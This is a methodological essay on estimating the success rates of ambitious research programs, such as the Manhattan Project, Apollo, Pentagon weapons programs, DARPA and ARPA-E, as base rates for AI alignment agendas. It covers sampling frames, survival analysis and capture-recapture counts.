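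Counting only all-out wartime efforts gives one success out of one, while counting every country that looked into a bomb during the war gives one out of five. The first count is misleading for most purposes because governments are more likely to go all out once early results are good. James Conant, an American science administrator, warned in September 1941 that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got", and the November forecast of three or four years depended on such an effort. Nobody is funding a typical alignment agenda on that scale, so the wider count is more relevant, though five cases are too few to support a precise figure.

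The Soviet Union also tried to land cosmonauts on the Moon during the Apollo years, but its N1 rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. The government then abandoned the program and kept it secret until the late 1980s. For almost two decades, a Western forecaster who listed the publicly known Moon programs would have missed the failed program most similar to Apollo. Jones, writing in 2015 about why Apollo succeeded, says only that the Soviets lost hope of winning and gave up.

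His main comparison is with later American programs. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to build a Moon base and send people to Mars. NASA estimated the cost at $500 billion, and political support collapsed. George W. Bush's administration began the Constellation program with much the same goals. In 2009 a review committee found the planned budget too small, and a year later President Obama proposed ending the program's funding. Congress kept the crew capsule and had NASA turn the rocket into a new one, the Space Launch System.

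Of the four programs that set out to put people on the Moon and have since ended, one succeeded. NASA's current program, Artemis, uses the capsule and rocket that survived Constellation. It is still running, so it has no outcome to count yet.

Jones scores five programs. He rates Apollo and the International Space Station as successes, the space shuttle and Constellation as partial successes, and the Space Exploration Initiative as a failure, for a success rate of 40%, or 80% if partial successes count. A forecaster who asked whether each program did what its founders first announced would probably pass only Apollo, for a rate of 20%. The shuttle never provided cheap, routine flights, and the space station is a scaled-down American design joined to a Russian one. Jones is more lenient because he thinks a program succeeds if it satisfies the customer. The rate also depends on which programs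 are counted, and Jones leaves out Mercury, Gemini and Skylab, all of which flew.

Jones also tries to explain the difference by checking the programs against 21 possible success factors, eight of which he considers necessary. With five programs and 21 factors, some factors will line up with the outcomes by chance. Others can be judged only afterwards. Apollo, the shuttle and the station all cost far more than anyone had expected, and Jones counts them as affordable because the government paid. Nobody could have checked Apollo against that criterion in 1961. Elsewhere, Jones warns that a halo effect makes successful projects look nearly perfect once people forget the problems.

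### Whether an agenda is a project or a route

The Manhattan Project was a collection of bets. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, lists three questions that governed the work from the summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction was possible, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether the materials could be made pure enough in large enough quantities. For most of its needs, the project tried several routes at once.

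| What the project needed | Routes that worked | Routes it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A material to slow neutrons in a reactor | Graphite, heavy water | Beryllium |
| Enriched uranium | Electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, thermal diffusion | Centrifuges |
| A bomb design | Uranium gun, plutonium implosion | Plutonium gun |

The Manhattan Project is one success out of one if we count projects, or seven out of ten if we count the routes it pursued. Even the second figure overstates how often such routes succeed, because we are looking at a project chosen for its success. If most of its routes had failed, there would probably have been no bomb and much less interest in the details.

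The experts judged the project's overall prospects better than they judged which technical routes would work. In May 1941 Enrico Fermi, who was leading the graphite experiments, gave graphite an even chance of working. Compton rated it less hopeful than beryllium or heavy water, and recommended going ahead with it mainly because the materials were available. Graphite produced the first chain reaction, in December 1942. In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences judged two enrichment methods, centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, "definitely adequate". The project dropped centrifuges within about a year. The final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb used electromagnetic separation, which the Academy committee's main report had not named. Work on centrifuges resumed after the war, and they are now the standard method, so a forecaster who in 1945 took their failure in the project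 as a failure of the technology would have been wrong.

A project that pursues several routes in parallel is much more likely to succeed than any one of those routes, just as a field can have far better odds than any one of its agendas. If four independent enrichment methods each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one worked.

An alignment agenda resembles a single route within a project, both in size and in being one of several bets on the same problem. There is a case for treating it as a whole project, since a plan like the Alignment Research Center's needs several steps to succeed in sequence. But an agenda lacks the Manhattan Project's main protection, which was having substitutes. Enriched uranium is the same material whatever machine produced it, and the thermal diffusion plant could even feed its output to the electromagnetic one. If one alignment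 agenda fails to explain how networks work, another agenda's results may not provide that explanation.

A single agenda is therefore usually more like one difficult route within the project, with several steps and little backup. The whole project is more like the field, or a funder with a large portfolio.

### The dispute over a new Manhattan Project

Calls for new Manhattan Projects are so common that Wellerstein could list examples for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Many recent calls concern AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

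Others want a similar effort to make AI safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for one but acknowledged that the phrase is a cliché and the analogy is imperfect. In the same month, Salon's *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety* (2023) called for an international project more ambitious than the original.

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, made the proposal closest to the moonshots discussed here. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the start of Trump's second term, he urged the government to massively increase funding for "neglected, moonshot approaches to AI alignment" and to pursue many of them at once.

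Most critics object to how such a project would work or what it would be for. The Federation of American Scientists article describes how secrecy kept Congress uninformed and hid rising costs, from Bush's guess of $400 million to the final $2 billion, yet failed to keep out Soviet spies. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls for a global effort to demilitarise technology instead. These are serious objections, particularly to a race for more powerful AI. But a secretive and dangerous project can still meet its technical goal, so they don't help a forecaster much in estimating the odds of success.

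Wellerstein also points out that the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took around 80% of the money, while the Los Alamos laboratory, the centre of the scientific work, took about 4%. Most of the project was engineering and construction based on physics that looked sound by the end of 1941. This affects the odds for alignment because, if the field still lacks its basic science, even a faithful copy of the Manhattan Project would spend most of its money on engineering and construction instead of the missing research.

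McGowan goes further and calls the project a fluke. He argues that most inventions take hundreds or thousands of trials, but the first full test of the bomb worked. He suggests that the theory happened to be unusually accurate, and that an explosion may be easier to achieve than a working engine, which fails if it explodes. He also wonders whether the government concealed failed tests, but offers no evidence that it did. "Fluke" seems too strong for a project whose advisers had good reasons to expect success before most of the money was spent. The word better describes how the bomb compares with the later megaprojects that cited it as a precedent, such as fusion power and the "War on Cancer". McGowan thinks most of those have failed to match it, but he gives examples rather than a count.

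McGowan's objection to diversified research is more of a challenge to Rosenblatt. The usual argument for backing many approaches is that at least one will probably work, but McGowan replies that the failure rate may be close to 100% for all of them until somebody develops the enabling method. Whether this applies to alignment depends on why agendas fail. Funding more of them helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons, as the rival methods of enrichment might have done, but adds little if they all need the same missing idea, unless one of them happens to find it. That exception matters because enabling ideas often come from research too. One of McGowan's own examples is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. About a hundred serious attempts to prove it failed before Grigori Perelman succeeded, using methods that another mathematician, Richard Hamilton, had developed.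 A funder who refused to back anyone until those methods existed would not have funded Hamilton's work on them.

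## Building a sample of programs without knowing how they ended

Two political scientists counted how many American government agencies had closed, and their answers differed ninefold. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that 27 (6%) had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. That is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article prints 62%.

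Kaufman's list could not include an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it over-represented durable ones. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between Kaufman's results and Lewis's. Kaufman covered only agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer. Lewis also counted an agency as closed if its name, location and function had all changed, even when its staff carried on.

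Lewis's list is an inception cohort, which includes everything that started in a given period and follows it forward regardless of outcome. A forecaster who wants a base rate for moonshots needs one too, but has to find out how each program ended, since some close because they have finished their work.

### Choosing the list

The forecaster first defines the population, meaning all the programs that the base rate should describe. It might be "research programs that began between 1990 and 2005, employed at least two full-time researchers, and promised a specific result that specialists then thought unlikely". The forecaster should write this definition down before looking at any names. Otherwise it tends to shift as cases come up, and a forecaster who knows how a program ended can easily dismiss a forgotten failure as never having been serious.

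The forecaster then draws the names from a list, called a sampling frame. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) points out that such lists are usually incomplete. For estimating a success rate, the date of the list matters more than its length. A list made before the outcomes were known can favour programs that looked promising, but it can't favour programs because they later succeeded. The forecaster should also use the original edition, because a funder's current website may leave out old programs that failed.

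Each kind of frame has its own gaps:

| Sampling frame | What it misses | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget lines | Private and secret work, and programs too small for their own line | Too high if small programs fail more often |
| A funder's list of new programs | Work that only other funders supported | Too high if this funder chooses unusually well |
| A dated survey of a field | Programs the author had not heard of, and any that began and ended between editions | Usually too high |

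A sampling frame can have large gaps. Only 62% of the agencies in Lewis's data had their own line in the federal budget. Someone who used budget lines as the frame would have missed the other 38%, and Lewis expected small agencies to be easier to close.

The gap between editions of a survey creates the same problem that affected Kaufman. Statisticians call it left truncation, and *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that ignoring it makes survival look better than it is. Annual surveys reduce the problem but can still miss a small research program that collapses within months.

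Asking researchers to name other programs will turn up some that are on no list. Baltes and Ralph warn that this method, snowball sampling, favours people with many connections. The names are still useful as a second list to check against the sampling frame, but adding them to it would bring back some of the bias it was meant to avoid.

### Entry rules and the draw

Next, the forecaster applies the same entry rules to every program on the list, using only documents from when that program began. The rules should cover each program's ambition, funding and stated goal.

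Without a rule limiting the sample to ambitious programs, ordinary projects get in and raise the success rate. If 100 moonshots succeed 5% of the time and 100 ordinary projects succeed 60% of the time, the combined rate is 32.5%, which describes neither group. The documents used to judge ambition have to predate the outcome, because a success often looks inevitable afterwards and someone might exclude it as not ambitious enough.

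Leaving out the funding rule has the opposite effect, because every proposal that nobody worked on would count as a failure and the success rate would fall towards zero. The rule about a stated goal is needed because nobody can check whether a program succeeded if it had no specific goal. But this rule excludes exploratory research, so the resulting base rate may not apply to an agenda that doesn't have a specific goal yet.

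The forecaster then numbers the remaining programs and uses a random number generator to choose among them. Baltes and Ralph think that a sample chosen any other way is probably not random. They also ask whether it makes sense to praise a sample as random when earlier filters have removed 99% of the population. A careful forecaster therefore reports how many programs were left after each filter, so that readers can judge what the sample represents.

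Replacing or dropping a program after the draw because its outcome is hard to find can inflate the success rate when failures are harder to trace than successes. Suppose the forecaster draws 100 programs, of which 10 succeeded, and can find the outcomes of 9 successes and 45 failures. Dropping the other 46 programs gives a success rate of 9 out of 54, or 17%. Keeping all 100 and marking those 46 as unknown gives a range of 9% to 55%. That range is very wide, but it includes the true rate of 10%, and more time in the archives will narrow it.

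The sample also has to be large. If 1% of programs succeed, a random sample needs about 300 programs to have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A case-control design avoids most of the work of investigating that many programs, but only if the forecaster can identify the successes in the whole list.

### Judging outcomes against the original goal

This work is best divided between people. One person reads only the launch documents and writes down the goal and any deadline. Two others compare that goal with what happened and independently mark the program as successful, finished without success, still running or unknown. Someone who did both jobs might read a vague promise generously because they knew the program had produced something useful.

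The people who judge outcomes also shouldn't know what the researchers hope to find. Many programs partly meet their goals, and someone who knows the study is meant to show how rarely moonshots work can unconsciously count each doubtful case as a failure.

When success is rare, mistaking even a small share of failures for successes greatly inflates the measured success rate. If 1% of programs succeed and the judges wrongly count 2% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is about 3%, three times the true rate. Wrongly counting a tenth of the successes as failures would only lower it from 1% to 0.9%. The most useful extra check is therefore to have someone else review every apparent success, which takes little work because there are so few.

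Forecasters also need a rule for programs that change form. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced every US federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003, recorded deaths separately from restructurings, and found that both were common. For research programs, a reasonable rule is to count one that merges or changes its name as a success only if its successor reaches the original goal. Without a rule, a forecaster may lose track of the program or credit it with whatever its successor achieved.

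### Programs that are still running

Some programs will have no outcome when the forecaster makes the count. These are censored cases. Here is an invented sample of ten programs at the end of 2026:

| Program | Started | Outcome | Years followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | Abandoned in 2012 | 2 |
| B | 2013 | Abandoned in 2015 | 2 |
| C | 2016 | Abandoned in 2018 | 2 |
| D | 2019 | Abandoned in 2021 | 2 |
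| E | 2023 | Still running | 3 |
| F | 2022 | Still running | 4 |
| G | 2021 | Still running | 5 |
| H | 2012 | Reached its goal in 2018 | 6 |
| I | 2014 | Reached its goal in 2022 | 8 |
| J | 2016 | Still running | 10 |

Two of the ten programs have succeeded and four are still running. Counting the running programs as failures gives a success rate of 20%, which is correct only if none of them ever succeeds. Leaving them out gives two out of six, or 33%, but this discards the information that all four have lasted longer than the abandoned programs did.

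The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each program for as long as anyone has followed it. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains the calculation for medical patients. Each time something happens, the researcher multiplies the share that had survived until then by the share that survives this event:

*S*(now) = *S*(before) × (1 − *d*/*n*)

*S* is the share of research programs still running, *n* is the number under observation just before one or more end, and *d* is the number that end at that point. *S* starts at 100%.

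| Years after starting | Programs under observation | What happens | Share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 abandoned | 100% × 6/10 = 60% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 reaches its goal | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 reaches its goal | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |

Programs E, F and G drop out of the calculation after three, four and five years, because nobody knows what will happen to them later. That leaves three programs under observation at year six. The share still running falls by 40 percentage points when four programs close and by 20 points at each success. The two falls from successes add up to an estimated 40% chance of reaching the goal within ten years. Statisticians call this sum the cumulative incidence of success.

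A common mistake is to treat the abandoned programs as censored too. Only the two successes then reduce the share, and the chance of success appears to be 1 − (2/3 × 1/2), or 67%. The *Pitfalls* tutorial explains that an event can still happen after a case is censored, but not after a competing event has ruled it out. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* gives the example of artificial hips. A patient who has died will never need the hip replaced, so treating deaths as censored makes hips appear to fail more often than they do.

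*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* suggests considering a correction for a competing event when it is at least as common as the event of interest. Abandonment is almost certainly more common than success among moonshots, so the correction matters even more there.

The method assumes that programs still running have the same prospects as earlier programs had at the same age. If recent programs are attempting harder problems, 40% is too high. The estimate is also very rough because only two or three programs are left in the later years.

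In this sample, leaving out the unfinished programs lowered the estimate from 40% to 33%, but doing so can also raise an estimate. If 100 programs start together and 10 will eventually succeed, the true success rate is 10%. If successes are slow, perhaps 2 programs have succeeded and 60 have closed after ten years, which gives 2 out of 62, or 3%. If successes are quick but struggling programs survive for years on small grants, all 10 may have succeeded by then while only 30 have closed, which gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. A forecaster needs to know which pattern is more common before guessing the direction of the error.

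Deadlines introduce a related bias. A program with a 2040 deadline can count as a success in 2026, but it can't count as having missed its deadline until 2040. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of 2,018 events with known outcomes, only 35 had deadlines after Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. An error of that size would more than double a rate of 1%, though it hardly matters for a rate near 50%.

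Lehmann's remedy is to exclude every case whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. For a twenty-year success rate in 2026, that means using only programs that started by 2006. The resulting rate is easy to understand and needs no assumption about unfinished programs, but it leaves out the most recent programs, which may be the most relevant. It seems sensible to calculate both this rate and the cumulative incidence, and to look for an explanation if they differ much.

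### From an annual rate to a chance of success

Problems need a different calculation from programs because a problem stays open when people give up on it. The annual success rate, *h*, is the chance that a problem open at the start of a year is solved during it. A forecaster can estimate *h* by dividing the number of solved problems by the total years all the problems spent open. If 40 problems were open for a combined 2,000 years and researchers solved 20 of them, the estimate of *h* is 1%. The unsolved problems are censored, but their years still count toward the total.

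A problem has a chance of 1 − *h* of staying open through any one year. If *h* is constant, the chance that someone solves it within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

At 1% a year, the chance is 9.6% within ten years and 26% within thirty. At 0.1% a year, it is 1.0% and 3.0%. Conversely, a 10% chance within thirty years corresponds to about 0.35% a year.

The formula can be badly wrong when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving half the problems in a class and no chance of solving the rest. The average rate in the first year is 5%, which implies they will solve 92% of the problems within fifty years. They will solve just under 50%, because the easy problems run out and the average rate falls. A forecaster should check whether older problems have a lower annual rate before using one figure for all of them.

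The formula also overstates the chance for a single program if *h* applies only while the program is running, since the program may close before the *T* years are up.

### Estimating the failures on neither list

Even a good sampling frame misses some programs, and two lists can give an idea of how many. Suppose one list contains 40 failed programs and another contains 30, with 12 on both. The second list found 12 of the 40 programs on the first, or 30%. If the lists are independent, it should also have found about 30% of all failed programs. Since it contains 30, there are about 100 in total:

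40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the lists name 58 different failed programs, so about 42 are on neither. If the forecaster also knows of 5 successes and is confident there were no others, the success rate is 5 out of 105, or 4.8%. Counting only the named failures would give 5 out of 63, or 7.9%. It is better to estimate the number of missing programs from failures alone, because successes are easier to find and including them would make the estimate of missing failures too low.

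Lists of research programs are rarely independent. The people who compile them read the same newsletters and attend the same conferences, so a program on one list is more likely than average to be on the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose there were 200 failures, 100 well known and 100 obscure. If the first list includes 40% of the well-known programs, the second independently includes 30% of them, and neither includes any obscure ones, the lists will have 40 and 30 names, typically with 12 in common. The formula still gives 100, and the forecaster has no sign that another 100 programs existed.

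The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one list covers universities and the other covers companies, because few programs will be on both, or if a program appears under different names and the forecaster doesn't recognise the match. If the forecaster missed three matches, the correct total would be 40 × 30 / 15, or 80, rather than 100. Even with perfect lists, an overlap of only 12 leaves the total uncertain by about 30 either way.

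Shared sources are probably the most common problem, so the result is usually best treated as a rough minimum. It will be more useful if the two lists come from very different sources, such as a funder's accounts and a survey of researchers.

### Two counts of technological jumps

AI forecasting has one good comparison of a targeted search with a roughly random sample, though it concerns sudden jumps in technology, known as discontinuities, rather than the success of research programs. The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how likely AI was to advance suddenly instead of gradually. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), it called the base rate of large jumps across all technologies "extremely low". By then it had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

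*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts then looked for historical data and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

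AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them (32%), according to the 2020 update of its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the group later found many where it wasn't looking for them.

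AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it described its results as a loose upper bound. Grace's list of open questions included what a more random sample would show.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere looked for jumps in progress in 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which its editors presumably compiled without thinking about jumps. After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, printing, radar and nuclear technology. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gave 4 out of 50, or 8%.

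Comparing 32% with 24% would suggest that the choice of sample made little difference, but the two studies also defined a jump differently:

| Sample | Large and robust jumps | Big jumps in Sempere's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 selected trends | 32% | Not measured |
| Sempere's 50 technologies | About 8% (assumed) | 24% |

Under the stricter definition, moving to the broader sample cuts the rate to about a quarter. Within Sempere's sample, the looser definition triples the rate, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

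This comparison depends on Sempere's assumption that a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test. A member of the AI Impacts team offered a partial check. The group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies, and Sempere had rated seven of those as having plausibly big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. If the same share of Sempere's 12 big jumps passed, the rate would be about 10% instead of 8%. But seven cases are very few, and somebody had suggested them to AI Impacts as likely jumps, so the others might pass less often.

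AI Impacts' definition also excludes a technology's first appearance, because a rise from zero would make every new technology count as an infinite jump. One critic noted that several of Sempere's cases look like first appearances, including aviation, spaceflight and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Without those three, Sempere's figure falls from 24% to 18%.

Another critic objected that almost anything looks continuous to someone who searches enough archives and tries enough variables. AI Impacts' own data give this some support. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates faster and seems to fit the earlier ships better.

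The unit of counting could also matter. Sempere counted whole technologies, some as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, while AI Impacts counted particular trends. A broad technology has more places for a jump to occur. But when Sempere compared the two groups, he found big jumps in 24% of each.

The annual rate of big jumps depends heavily on the date from which the wait is counted. Sempere found that the average wait was 1,055 years from a technology's first mention, or about 0.1% a year. When he started no earlier than 1750 and left out printing, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. Both averages cover only technologies that did jump, so they leave out waits that were still going on. To account for this, he multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at all, which gave a rate of 0.1% a year.

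Even a perfect count might not answer the original question. A third critic thought 24% was a reasonable probability of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but much too high for one around the time AI first reaches roughly human ability. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating the odds that a field will ever succeed as the odds that it will succeed by a particular date.

Both studies also relied on people who knew the history and what they were looking for. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps had led him to find too many, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. The selection in AI Impacts' cases can also affect later work. A reader of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its examples came largely from those cases and so left out important technologies that had developed gradually.

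Sempere's list is much better for studying jumps than success. Wikipedia's editors compiled it long after most of the technologies had proved useful. It includes perpetual motion machines but hardly any other inventions that never worked, so a forecaster who used it to estimate how often ambitious programs succeed would get an answer close to 100%.

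## Success rates in lists that include the failures

Few studies have measured the success rate of ambitious programs using a list that includes the failures. The best ones cover American weapons programs, high-risk research agencies, construction megaprojects and open problems in mathematics. They report success rates from under 1% to over 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the studies defined success and how much of the risky work was already done when their counts began.

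### Weapons programs that never reached the field

The Pentagon's largest programs file regular cost reports, so their failures are unusually easy to trace. In *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, McNicol (2017) of the Institute for Defense Analyses used these reports to follow 312 programs that entered engineering development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. He classed a program as cancelled if it produced no complete units, or only units for testing and development. By that definition, 58 of the 312 programs (19%) were cancelled.

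Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of the start of engineering development, although one came after more than 19 years. Even the youngest programs were about seven years old when McNicol counted, so later cancellations are unlikely to change the cancellation rate much. An earlier study, *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015), found 53 cancellations among 278 programs, also 19%. The two studies share most of their programs, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation.

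The main weakness of both counts is that they include a program only after it passes Milestone B, the review that permits engineering development to begin. McNicol names 12 more cancelled programs that he left out because they had not passed this review or were not classed as major programs. Adding them would raise the cancellation rate to 70 out of 324, or 22%. Ideas abandoned before anyone filed a report on them appear in neither figure. A forecaster who applies the 19% to speculative research makes the same mistake as one who counts the atomic bomb program as starting in 1942, after most of the scientific doubt had been resolved.

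A program can also reach production without succeeding. Of 162 completed programs, 24 delivered less than half the planned quantity. If all 24 counted as failures, the failure rate would rise from 19% to at least 26%. But one of them is the F-22 fighter, which went into service despite reaching only 29% of its planned quantity. McNicol found no clear line between a deep cut and a cancellation.

Falling budgets predicted cancellations better than poor performance did. Of the 58 cancellations, 32 came in two periods when procurement funding was dropping, 1986 to 1994 and 2009 to 2013. That is 2.3 a year, compared with about 0.7 a year the rest of the time. Rising costs mattered less. McNicol and colleagues could estimate cost growth for 176 programs. Of those whose unit cost had grown by at least half, 20% were cancelled, compared with about 12% of the others. They had estimates for fewer than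 half of the cancelled programs, so the true rates are probably higher in both groups. Successive reforms of the Pentagon's purchasing rules made little difference to cancellations.

A program's chance of cancellation could depend heavily on when it entered development. The Pentagon, the White House or Congress eventually cancelled 42% of the programs that entered engineering development in 1987–1989, but only 1 of the 16 that entered in the next four years. McNicol and colleagues suggest that the first group's high rate may be explained by the end of the Cold War and a burst of new programs that later budgets could not support. A forecaster who used only one of these periods would estimate the chance of cancellation at either 42% or 6%, depending on the period, for much the same kind of program.

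Failures that share a cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. If one budget cut ends ten programs, the forecaster learns little about the ten designs. McNicol and colleagues wanted to separate programs that had failed from those that had lost their funding or their purpose, but lacked the resources to do it for every case. The 19% figure therefore does not fully separate technical failures from programs that ended because priorities in Washington changed. An alignment agenda can also end because its funder loses interest, and a forecaster has to decide whether that counts against the idea or only against the program.

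### What a sample of completed programs leaves out

A better-known defence statistic comes from RAND, another American research institute. In 2006 RAND found that the cost of weapons programs grew by an average of 46% over the estimate at Milestone B, according to DefenceTalk's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007). RAND used only completed programs, since nobody knows the final cost of an unfinished one. Someone who reads the 46% as the whole risk of starting a weapons program would therefore overlook the chance of getting no weapon, which happened in nearly one in five of the programs in McNicol's data.

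A sample of only completed programs cannot be used to estimate how often programs fail, but leaving out cancelled programs seems to have had less effect on average cost growth. McNicol and colleagues found average growth of 32% in 151 programs that were not cancelled and 42% in the 25 cancelled ones they could measure, or about 33% for the two groups together. The figure for cancelled programs is probably too low, because it misses cost increases between the last usable report and the end of the program, but the bias from leaving them out still looks modest.

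Averages of completed programs also leave out slow ones. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) reports average cost growth of 37% for 45 completed programs that passed Milestone B between 1987 and 2002. The average excludes four others from the late 1990s that had very high cost growth, because they were still unfinished in 2016. If their costs had doubled, including them would raise the average to about 42%. RAND partly avoided this problem in a follow-up study by comparing development costs five years after Milestone B, a point that many unfinished programs had already reached.

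A list of only failures is no better. The Washington Post's *Why the Pentagon Spent $46B on 12 Weapon Programs it Never Finished* (2014) reports an analysis of at least a dozen programs that never became operational, including the Comanche helicopter and the Army's Future Combat System. A reader can't tell from this list whether the Pentagon finishes nine programs in ten or one in ten.

### DARPA's new programs of 1991

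The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research, so its record should be closer to a moonshot's. In *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson (2001) documented 124 products that had passed from DARPA to the armed services over forty years, but they had no matching list of programs that produced nothing. To include failures, they identified 18 programs that began around 1991 and followed each one.

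Twelve of the 18 (67%) led to something the military adopted, in a system already in use or a major one under development. Five had failed and one was still in progress. The result surprised Richardson and colleagues, who had expected about 25%. A study of new products in industry suggested a success rate of 18% to 25% for projects at a similar stage.

Part of the explanation is that 1991 was an unusual year. Five of the programs existed to get technology into use, and four were consortia that shared costs with industry. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 84%. DARPA paid for the study, and much of the evidence came from interviews with people who had run the programs. Richardson and colleagues also left out one program, on illegal drugs, because they thought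 it wasn't typical of the agency. The count may still be right, but it would be unwise to quote 67% as the success rate of high-risk research.

The definition of success matters even more. Richardson and colleagues rated the impact of each adopted product as significant, very significant or disruptive, and reserved "disruptive" for advances like the internet and stealth aircraft. None of the 12 successes from 1991 received that rating. If a moonshot has to be disruptive to count, DARPA's record for the year is 0 out of 18. Laplace's rule then gives the next program a 5% chance, though even with a true success rate of 15%, 18 attempts would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Ten years may also be too short to tell whether a technology is disruptive.

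Before starting on the 1991 programs, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s from documents, interviews and the agency's records, but it contained only half of the 12 successes they later found. Earlier arguments about memory would not predict this. DARPA's managers leave after a few years, and contractors often neglect to mention who paid for the early work. People evidently forget modest successes too, so the gap between remembered successes and remembered failures may be narrower for ordinary programs than for famous ones. That would help forecasters somewhat, but it would do little for a funder who cares about successes on the scale of the internet.

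Record keeping at DARPA was still a problem more than a decade later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) concluded that the agency defined and tracked adoption too inconsistently for anyone to calculate a reliable rate. Even a reliable rate would have covered only completed programs. GAO recommended regular reviews of how each program's technology would reach users, and wider sharing of technical data from finished programs. The Defense Department declined, and GAO eventually closed its recommendations as not implemented.

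The Pentagon has better figures for less speculative work. GAO found an average adoption rate of over 70% among defence programs that mostly choose fairly mature technologies. It also reported officials' estimates that military users had committed later funding to 88 of the 175 Rapid Innovation program projects that began in 2011 (50%). These rates are close to the 67% for DARPA's 1991 programs, another reason to suspect that much of the work DARPA started that year was not very speculative.

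Adam Russell, who worked at several agencies modelled on DARPA and led the American health version in its first months, thinks the lack of data is partly deliberate. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that an agency cannot be attacked over information it never collected. He cites an "unofficial consensus" that 5% to 30% of programs should succeed. This is a view of how much risk such an agency ought to take, not a measured base rate. Russell would like agencies to record managers' predictions for each program and compare them with the results. That would let forecasters learn how often such programs work and whether the people running them can tell in advance.

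### Energy research that is still too young to judge

ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, has kept better records since it began funding projects in 2009. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that roughly half of its projects had published results in peer-reviewed journals, a quarter had received follow-on funding and 13% had obtained patents. But ARPA-E's purpose is to transform how people produce and use energy, and AIP, a publisher of science policy news, reported at the time that none of the projects had yet proved transformative.

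That zero is weak evidence against the projects, because transformative technologies usually take decades to succeed. Magnetic tape and magnetic disks, for example, needed more than forty years of development before they stored information more cheaply than print. DARPA's then director seems too pessimistic in telling the National Academies that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" in this kind of work, since people can eventually tell whether a technology replaced its rivals. But a forecaster who wants an answer within a few years has to use a substitute measure such as patents, which may have little to do with the original goal.

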